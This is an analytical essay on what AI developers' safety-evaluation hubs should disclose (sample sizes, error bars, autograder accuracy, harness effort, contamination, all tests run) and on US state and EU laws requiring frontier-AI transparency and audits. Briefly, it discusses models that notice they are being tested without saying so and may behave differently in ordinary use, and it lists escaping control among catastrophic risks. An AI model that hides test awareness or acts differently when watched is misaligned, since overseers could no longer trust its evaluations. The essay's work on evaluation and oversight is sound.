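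## Disclosure standards that would make a hub informative

An auditor can only confirm what a developer has written down, and most published scores come with very little explanation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of roughly 50,000 combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 model-test pairs. For these pairs, the outsiders disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none.

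Some of these gaps may reflect how the researchers collected the results, since they took many from leaderboards and could have missed details that appeared elsewhere. Still, in just over half of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Readers can't tell why the scores differ without knowing the settings.

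Several groups have proposed better reporting of safety evaluations. The most detailed proposal is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), in which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge after consulting 23 experts. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, had already published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* in March 2025, which sorts details of biology tests by how widely developers should share them. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 advises outside evaluators, as does *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) from NAAIMES, the international network of government evaluators. These documents and the faults of existing hubs suggest ten things that a hub entry should state, although none of the documents is about hubs.

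### The claim, the model and the questions

An entry should begin with the claim the test supports. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model can do something when testers try hard to bring it out, that its safeguards withstand a certain kind of attack, and that one model does better than another under the same conditions. In a comparison, every model may get the same tools and budget, which can hold back a model that needs different tools, so a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Stating the claim helps keep readers from treating a ranking as an upper limit on ability.

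The entry should then identify the exact model, its settings and the safeguards that were on, because readers may otherwise apply the score to a product that nobody tested. NAAIMES warns that the same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it, because some providers compress the model or limit how much text it can take in. Safeguards can also affect scores. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did better with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, although removing safeguards is supposed to reveal a model's full ability. They recommend testing both versions.

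Readers also need to know how many questions the test contained, who wrote them and how the developer chose them. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately throughout 99% of its long election conversations on the API, but the hub entry doesn't give the number of conversations. With 100 conversations, a true failure rate of 5% would still be plausible, while with 1,000, a rate above 2% would be unlikely.

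A hub entry should name the version of the test and include a typical question, because one version can reveal an improvement that another misses. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both o1 and the newer o3. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so o3 had improved at a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI did nothing wrong, since it published its results before SecureBio made the recommendation.

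### How much could be chance

Much of the current advice on uncertainty goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which showed AI researchers how to apply the ordinary statistics of experiments to language-model tests. Error bars show a score's margin of error, and they help keep readers from mistaking a lucky score for an improvement, or a perfect score for proof that a model never fails.

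Haiku 5.5 had a perfect score on one of Anthropic's tests, where it responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests. The usual formula for a margin of error gives zero here, which can't be right. A better method is to ask how high the true failure rate could be before 300 safe answers in a row became very unlikely. If the model fails at a rate p, and the requests are a random sample, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

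p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The perfect score is therefore consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1%, the 95% one-sided upper limit. That limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests, so Anthropic would need about 3,000 requests without a failure to lower it to 0.1%.

Even the 1% limit depends on the requests being a random sample of the harmful election requests people send. Anthropic says only that it based them on patterns in real use. The true rate could be well above 1% if real users are more inventive than Anthropic's staff, or well below it if the staff focused on difficult cases.

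Repeating the same questions can make a result look more certain than it is. In the hub's test of harmful coding requests, Anthropic ran 61 requests 10 times each, and Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%. If those were 610 independent results, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But if the model always treated a given request the same way, the extra runs would add nothing, and the margin would be about 9 points. The right figure is between the two, and readers can't work it out without the results for each request. This uncertainty could easily matter to the entry's comparison with Opus 5.5, which refused 81.0%.

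Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) go beyond error bars with a statistical model that also estimates how difficult each question is. NIST, the US standards agency that published their work, illustrated the method with data from 22 leading models on three tests. A hub doesn't need such an elaborate method and could start by reporting the number of questions, the number of runs and an ordinary 95% interval.

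### How often the autograder is wrong

An error bar can't correct for a bad autograder. To do that, readers need to know what share of unsafe answers the autograder catches and what share of safe answers it wrongly flags. The reported rate combines the two:

reported rate = share caught × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an autograder flags 2% of answers as unsafe and catches 80% of the truly unsafe ones. If it never flags a safe answer, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.8 = 2.5%. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the true rate p satisfies 0.02 = 0.8p + 0.01(1 − p), so p = 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%.

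In 10,000 answers, about 127 would be unsafe, and the autograder would catch 101 of them. It would also flag 99 of the 9,873 safe answers, so nearly half of the 200 reported failures would be false alarms. Even a 1% false-alarm rate has a large effect because safe answers are so much more common than unsafe ones. If the rate were 2%, false alarms alone could account for all 200 reported failures, and the true rate of unsafe answers could be zero.

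McCaslin and colleagues want developers to say whether they compared the autograder with people or with another autograder, and to report how well the two agreed. This is useful, but a single measure of agreement isn't enough for a safety hub. If a human expert judges 2% of answers unsafe, an autograder that labels every answer safe will agree with the expert 98% of the time. The hub should therefore publish both the share of unsafe answers the autograder labels safe and the share of safe answers it labels unsafe.

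If 2% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 300 would contain only about 6 unsafe ones, too few to estimate what share the autograder misses. A developer could instead collect unsafe answers from older or deliberately weakened models and test the autograder on those. To show that the false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, people would have to read about 300 safe answers and find that the autograder flagged none of them, by the rule of three.

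The autograder may also favour some models over others. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised models from their own family and gave them higher scores. This bias is a concern whenever a developer uses one of its models to grade another, as Anthropic does in its test of political even-handedness. It matters most when a hub compares the developer's models with those of competitors.

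### Effort, leaked questions and models that notice the test

A low score on a test of a dangerous skill is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. OpenAI wants evaluators to report the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its harness condensed earlier work and kept the important parts available, so a developer that tested it without this feature would underestimate the model.

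The harness also matters when testing safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept inserting its jailbreak for GPT-5.5 throughout a conversation. Testing only single prompts could have missed how well the attack works once someone automates it.

An entry should state how long the testers worked, how many attempts they allowed and what they spent on computing. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $5, an attacker will spend an average of $250 per success. A table that showed only the 2% success rate might make the attack look impractical.

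If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on a set of questions and then report its score on the same questions, the score will probably be too high. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in bringing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it recommends using 70–80% of the questions to adjust prompts and keeping the rest for the final score. The same mistake in a safety test would be to train a model's refusals on the test questions and then report how well it refuses them.

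An entry should also describe how the developer checked for *contamination*, where a model has seen the questions in training or finds the answers online during the test, and how many successes the developer discarded because of this or other shortcuts. It should include how many questions the model refused in tests of ability, since a model may well be able to answer a question it refuses.

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. NAAIMES recommends reporting any signs that a model mentioned being tested, but notes that a model can notice a test without saying so. A report of no signs of awareness is therefore weak unless the developer also states where it looked. Even then, the report can't establish that the model would behave the same way in ordinary use.

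### Other tests, old tests and thresholds

The most valuable addition to a hub would be a list of every safety test the developer ran on the model. Without it, the developer can publish only the best 4 of 12 results and make the model look a standard deviation safer than it is. The list should name each test, say when it was run and give a reason for withholding any result. It should also include the different settings used for each test, because running one test in five ways and publishing the best result has much the same effect. The developer needs a rule for what counts as a test, such as anything with at least 100 prompts. Registering each test before running it would also help, by making it harder to drop one unnoticed.

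Tests also need version numbers and dates. NAAIMES suggests a three-part number, such as 1.0.0, in which the first part changes after a major redesign, the second after smaller additions and the third after a bug fix. Such numbering would prevent readers from mistaking a harder test for a worse model. When METR added tasks to its time-horizon test and changed the software it ran on, it announced the changes and retested models under the new setup. Hubs should do the same, and developers should explain why they retire a test.

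Finally, the entry should say what result would have changed the developer's decision, and whether the developer decided this before the test. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI systems in high-stakes fields, describes a test that had no such threshold. A report-writing system received a high average score of 0.92, but the researchers had not set a minimum for each part of the assessment in advance. With a minimum of 0.80 for every part, the system would have failed on two.

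Developers should also give a reason for each threshold. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry results only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison with experts is imperfect, because they took a harder version of the virology test, but it is much more informative about the danger than a comparison with earlier models.

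Hubs should also adopt two further STREAM criteria on decisions, under which developers report how long the responsible staff had to consider the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant. Reporting the time available would have helped answer complaints in 2025 that OpenAI was rushing its tests.

### What the proposals leave out

The table compares the four proposals. "Partly" means a proposal covers some of the item or treats it as advice for evaluators, without clearly calling for it in the published report.

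| What an entry should state | STREAM | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI's playbook | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Model, settings and safeguards | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Number and source of questions | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Autograder's accuracy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Effort and budget | Yes | Mostly for trusted experts only | Yes | Yes |
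| Contamination and evaluation awareness | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| All tests run | No | No | No | No |
| Versions and retired tests | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Threshold for a decision | Yes | No | No | No |

No proposal calls for a public list of all tests. STREAM comes closest to a complete standard for a single test, but a developer could get full marks by describing its good results and leaving out the bad ones. STREAM also covers only sets of test questions about chemistry and biology, not trials with human participants or open-ended attempts to break a model's safeguards.

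OpenAI's playbook has the strongest guidance on harnesses and on how scores can mislead, perhaps because OpenAI has seen many tests of its own models go wrong. Its main weakness is that it is advice to outsiders and doesn't commit OpenAI to reporting its own tests the same way. NAAIMES excludes tests of safeguards and refusals, which make up much of a typical hub, though most of its advice would apply to those too.

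Reed and colleagues, who all helped write STREAM, used it to score three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on its best-documented test, but only 8 of 22 on another. The best result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report was 11 of 23, and for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report it was 5 of 19.

These scores are low, given that McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. The companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed, but the scorers picked them because they were among the most detailed available. In the overall count, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. None of the reports gave an example question, fully explained how the testers brought out the model's abilities,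 or stated which results would have changed the conclusion.

Like the transparency indices, STREAM scores only disclosure. The results from 2025 may not hold for the much longer system cards of late 2026.

### A hub entry rewritten

Anthropic reports its result for harmful election requests as a single figure, 100%, with a short description of the test. The table shows what a full disclosure might add. The middle column comes from Anthropic's hub, and the right-hand column is invented.

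| Item | Anthropic's entry for Haiku 5.5 | Possible additions (all invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claude should refuse harmful election requests and answer legitimate ones | Estimates how often the model helps with a single harmful request; does not cover persistent attackers |
| Model and settings | Haiku 5.5, on the API without added instructions and on claude.ai | Same version as at launch; low reasoning setting; no extra filters |
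| Questions | 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, based on patterns in real use | Staff wrote 400 and adapted 200 from real conversations; two-thirds are in English; one example appears below |
| Result and uncertainty | Safe answers to all 300 harmful requests; refused 0.33% of legitimate ones | One run per request; for similar requests, the true failure rate could be up to 1.1% |
| Autograder | – | Caught 90 of 100 unsafe answers from older models; wrongly flagged 1 of 400 safe answers |
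| Effort | Single messages | One attempt per request; no jailbreaks |
| Contamination and awareness | – | No test requests found in the training data; the model's reasoning mentioned a test in 9 of the 300 harmful cases |
| Other tests | Also reports a test with longer conversations; refers readers to the system card | Five election tests run; three results published; two withheld because they describe current influence campaigns |
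| Version | – | Version 2.0.0, September 2026; Haiku 4.5 scored 99.7% on the old version and 98.3% on this one |
| Threshold | – | Set before testing: more than 6 unsafe answers would have delayed the release |

The limit in the fourth row is 1.1% rather than 1% because the invented autograder misses one unsafe answer in ten. The version row would help anyone following Haiku over time, since it shows that Haiku 4.5's lower score came from a harder test. The nine cases in which the model mentioned a test would justify some caution about the perfect score, though most readers would probably still find the result reassuring.

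Few people will want to read all this for every test. Reuel and colleagues address this by presenting the same data both as a plain-language summary for officials and other non-specialists and as full technical details for researchers. A hub could do the same, with a link from each summary to the details. For example, the summary might report that the model helped with none of 300 harmful election requests but could still fail on about one in every hundred similar ones.

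Most of the additions would take little work because the developer's staff already have the information. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples, they found that many criteria take only a few sentences. Checking the autograder against human graders would take more work, but without that check, neither the developer nor its readers know how far to trust the score.

### What should stay secret

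Developers should keep most test questions private so that they stay out of training data. They can still give readers most of what they need by publishing one typical question, the number of questions, and how they chose them. Questions that come from real users' conversations also raise a privacy problem, which developers can reduce by rewriting them.

Dangerous information is another exception. A report on a biology test can include an example question with the name of the virus removed. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, the hub can report how often the method works without describing it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such details could circulate more widely once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months.

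McCaslin and colleagues want a detailed public account of the testers' methods, because readers can't otherwise judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little effort by the testers. The forum would instead share most of the detail only with trusted experts, since it might help people misuse the model, though it acknowledges that many experts favour publishing it. The best compromise is probably to always publish the hours, attempts and computing budget, and withhold only the techniques that would help an attacker. The forum itself suggests that the hours could be public.

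Another part of the forum's advice is more troubling because the public would learn least about the most dangerous models. The forum reports some experts' view that developers should be more open when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, and says that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private when a model has crossed a danger threshold. There are sound security reasons for this, but outside confirmation matters most for these models.

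STREAM gives developers credit for a detail they withhold if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen it and the report includes that body's statement. The statement needs to be specific enough that the reviewer can be held to it, such as "we read all 300 questions and found that they matched the published description" rather than "an outside expert reviewed our methods." It is better still if the reviewer publishes the statement independently. SecureBio has released its own reports on models it tested before launch, including GPT-5.5, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary.

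An outside body can also hold the test questions. In August 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme began with image analysis in scientific fields, not safety, but the same arrangement could work for jailbreaks or election requests. It would keep the questions private and give readers an independent score.

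A developer that keeps its test questions private could publish a digital fingerprint of the test file before running the test. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if even one character does. An outsider who later sees the file in confidence can recalculate the code and confirm that the developer did not remove awkward questions after seeing the results. The fingerprint can't show that the questions were good or that the model had never trained on them.

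### What disclosure alone can settle

Of the four questions a reader can ask about a hub, disclosure helps most with whether the test is relevant to the risk that matters. A reader who knows the claim, the kind of question, the safeguards and the effort can judge this without access to the company, except where the model may have recognised the test.

Disclosure is less useful for checking whether the score is correct. It would show how much chance and grading errors could have affected the score, but outsiders would have to rely on the developer's figure for the autograder's accuracy, and they still couldn't repeat tests on internal models.

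A developer cannot prove by disclosure alone that it has included its unfavourable results. But if it published a list of all the tests it ran, leaving one out would make the list false. A false statement is riskier for the company than an omission, and easier for an employee to report.

Good record-keeping only partly shows whether an evaluation result still holds for the system in use. Readers can learn from dates and version numbers which model the developer tested and when, but not whether the company has since changed a filter or, like Anthropic, left one off by mistake.

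## What the law requires developers to publish and have audited

The reporting standards proposed by researchers and industry bodies are voluntary, so several governments now require developers to publish some information. California was the first American state to do this, in 2025. Its legislature explained that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as built on the same template, and Illinois also requires a yearly audit. The European Union has its own rules.

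### What the three states require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to do that many. The heavier duties apply to *large frontier developers*, those that together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

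The laws deal only with *catastrophic risk*, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Sycophancy, hallucinations and political bias, which make up much of the existing hubs, fall outside this definition. So does harm that builds up one user at a time, such as bad advice to people in distress.

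A large developer must publish a safety framework on ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, the security of its model weights and its use of outside assessors. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The law also requires the developer to comply with its own framework.

Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, with basic facts such as the supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. In California and New York, a developer that used no outside evaluators can simply say so.

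Large developers must also send state officials summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential and do not appear in any hub.

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois text sets no later date for transparency reports, so developers apparently owe those from January 2027.

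### Europe sends the details to a regulator

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, roughly the large-scale dangers these models could pose. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Those that don't sign it may use other methods. The duties began on 2 August 2025. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission could demand information, get access to models or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

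Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The report explains how the company assessed the model's risks and why it considers them acceptable. Signatories publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore learn much more than readers of a system card do, and the public may learn less than it would under the American laws.

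The code also calls for independent external evaluators to test the models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a reference article, a signatory can skip this testing if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

The first exception depends partly on comparable benchmark results, so a developer's own scores could help excuse it from outside testing. The second reflects the shortage of evaluators, but it could leave the most unusual models without an outside test, because few people know how to examine them. Even when neither exception applies, the code requires an evaluation of the model but doesn't clearly require an audit of the company.

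The table compares the main duties. The European fine is the maximum in the act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later | 2 August 2025; enforcement a year later |
| Published | Framework; transparency reports | Framework; transparency reports | Framework; transparency reports; redacted audit report | Summaries where needed |
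| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Varies with the harm |
| Outside examination | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Model evaluation, with two exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

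For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. A company with €10 billion in annual revenue could face a European fine of €300 million, or 3%.

### When a system card or hub is enough

All three states accept a system card or model card in place of a separate transparency report, provided it contains the required information. The wording covers any "larger document", so a hub page could probably qualify if it was complete and published by release day. OpenAI's hub would not have qualified when it launched because it left out severe risks. Anthropic's hub comes closer, since its entries give release dates and usually summarise severe-risk tests, but an entry would still need to include all the required information.

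The three laws require far less disclosure than researchers have proposed. None of them requires developers to disclose the number of test questions, a margin of error or the autograder's accuracy. California and Illinois encourage developers to match industry best practice but don't require it. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did poorly against the STREAM criteria, might well have contained enough test detail to comply.

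The deadline could make more difference. In 2025, Google and xAI released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, then published their cards weeks later. A large developer that did this now with a frontier model would risk a fine in California. Google said at the time that its release was experimental. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, but that exemption would be hard to apply to a model the general public was using.

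Only Illinois requires large developers to publish their summaries in machine-readable form, to make their claims easier to verify. This would help researchers collect and compare results, but not find details that the developer left out.

### False and misleading statements

The three states ban frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies wherever the statement appears, including on a hub. It doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

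Suppose a large developer runs 12 tests of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Eight give alarming results, but the developer publishes only the other four and calls the risk low. Every published score is correct, but the overall statement is probably misleading. If the tests were part of the assessments under its framework, the developer has also failed to summarise their results as the law requires. These legal duties protect readers better than a voluntary hub does, but they cover only catastrophic risk. A developer could leave eight bad results on hallucinations off its page without breaching these laws, though other laws against deceiving customers might apply.

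The good-faith exception matters because companies can be wrong about their own safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic described a risk from its models as very low, unaware that its biological-weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms. Anthropic itself later corrected the estimate, which suggests good faith. Whether a company in that position acted reasonably would depend on how carefully it had checked its safeguards.

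Fines alone won't do much to deter false statements. In the earlier example, a false result let a developer release a model early and earn an extra $50 million. A $1 million fine would leave it $49 million ahead, even if it were certain to be caught. Several false statements could bring several fines, though, and lost business might cost far more. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. The penalty clauses also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under them.

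Employees may be the most likely people to expose a false statement about an internal test. The California and Illinois laws protect staff who work on serious safety risks when they report violations or dangers. The laws also require large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel, and an employee who uses it is entitled to monthly updates on what the company has done in response.

### What an Illinois auditor can see

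The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to work at its offices and may restrict copying or note-taking.

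The act gives an auditor access to much more than a reader of a hub can see, but its wording leaves room for disputes. An auditor would have a strong claim to the release records and the full results of the tests in the framework. The act doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or direct access to models, and it doesn't name anyone to settle disagreements about what access is necessary. Two audits under the same law could therefore give very different levels of assurance.

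In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The report must describe the methods and information used and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

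Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the act lets the developer redact that version too, so the officials might see no more than the public does. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, which preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

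The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer could hire its auditor in December 2028 and publish the first report well into 2029. By then, the developer may have replaced the models the auditor examined.

### How independent is the auditor?

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on its findings. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as a developer hiring a firm it has invested in or promising a bonus for a clean report.

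But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors in Gujarat reported false pollution readings under the same arrangement. The act doesn't require developers to change auditors after a few years, limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, or expressly ban auditors from selling consulting work to the developers they audit. A firm that earns 60% of its income from one AI developer would have an obvious reason to keep that developer happy. The act doesn't define "financial interest", but ordinary audit fees presumably don't count, or no developer could pay its auditor.

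The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier safety. No public body has to license the auditor or re-check its work. Requiring a signed report is useful because it puts one person's reputation at stake.

### How a vague framework could pass

Under the act, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the whole section on frameworks and reporting. That includes whether the framework covers all ten subjects, whether transparency reports came out on time with the required results, and whether the company made misleading claims about catastrophic risk. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the audit modest because it checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the safeguards are adequate. The Center is right that the audit doesn't judge adequacy, but its description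 makes the audit sound narrower than it is.

Still, none of those checks requires the auditor to decide whether a danger threshold is too high. The auditor recommends ways to improve the company's compliance rather than the safety of its models.

Suppose two developers each find that their new model raises beginners' scores on a test of planning a biological attack from 20% to 50%. They have written different frameworks:

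- The first developer promises to "apply safeguards we consider appropriate" and says it "may seek expert advice".
- The second promises not to release any model that more than doubles beginners' scores until outside specialists have spent 200 hours trying to break its safeguards.

Suppose two companies each release a model after 20 hours of testing by their own staff. The first had promised safeguards that its managers considered appropriate, and advice if they chose to seek it. The managers considered the safeguards appropriate and chose not to seek advice, so the auditor finds that the company kept its promises. The second had promised 200 hours of testing and the use of outside specialists, so its auditor must report a material deviation, and the attorney general can seek a fine. The second company faces this penalty because its promise was more specific, even though the two models may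 be equally dangerous.

A lawyer for the second company might sensibly advise it to adopt the first company's wording. The second company would have to publish the change and its reasons, which could be embarrassing, but it wouldn't need anyone's permission. The NYU center found similar commitments in real frameworks, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor can't meaningfully test.

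The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while Illinois requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The first company's framework might therefore violate New York's law, which doesn't require an audit, but satisfy the Illinois law, which auditors check. Adding "in detail" to the Illinois act would give auditors a better basis for objecting to vague promises, though a detailed framework can still set a dangerous threshold.

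### Support, opposition and the shortage of auditors

New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but dropped it from the final law after months of negotiation and industry pressure, according to the NYU center. Illinois kept its requirement with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies already publish frameworks and work with outside assessors, so complying would probably cost them less than it would cost a competitor that does neither. That may be part of why they supported the requirement, though it doesn't make their support insincere.

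The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. They called the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a similar argument on 1 December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he wanted lawmakers to define what an audit measures and against which standards, perhaps with help from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

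The NYU center considers the opponents' argument weak. Companies have almost 18 months between the law's signing and the first audit duty, and the law's demand for audits should encourage people to enter the field. Auditors can also check whether a company follows its own framework without agreeing on how safe a model should be.

The center is probably right about a basic compliance audit. If ten developers each needed eight safety specialists for half a year, the audits would take 40 person-years annually. That is a large but not impossible share of the few hundred full-time assessors in Brundage and colleagues' estimate, and ordinary auditors could check many of the records. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before 2028, which would also give auditors practice.

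The objection about standards is stronger. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet settled what those are for AI safety. The NYU center wants the Illinois emergency management agency to issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. Without it, a developer could choose the firm that interprets the standards least strictly. Unlike the European code, the Illinois act has no exemption for a developer that can't find a qualified auditor, so a severe shortage could lead developers to hire weak auditors.

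### A federal law could replace the state rules

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that would override these state rules, and an executive order can't repeal them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones.

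Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

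The bill would also address the main weakness of the Illinois audit. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, and the government would set minimum requirements for their frameworks. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the verifier a reason to be strict even though the developer pays it.

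However, the test of adequacy is loose. Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a model with expected benefits of $20 billion could pass. Many people would consider that risk unacceptable, and nobody can estimate the risk or the benefits with much confidence.

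In an outline of 19 November, Trahan proposed instead that states could keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but speakers at the December panel doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

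The original bill in Congress would give large developers up to a year after enactment to hire their first compliance auditor. If Congress overrode the Illinois law immediately, there could be a period with no compulsory audits. AVERI, which otherwise praised the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases, wants the state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.
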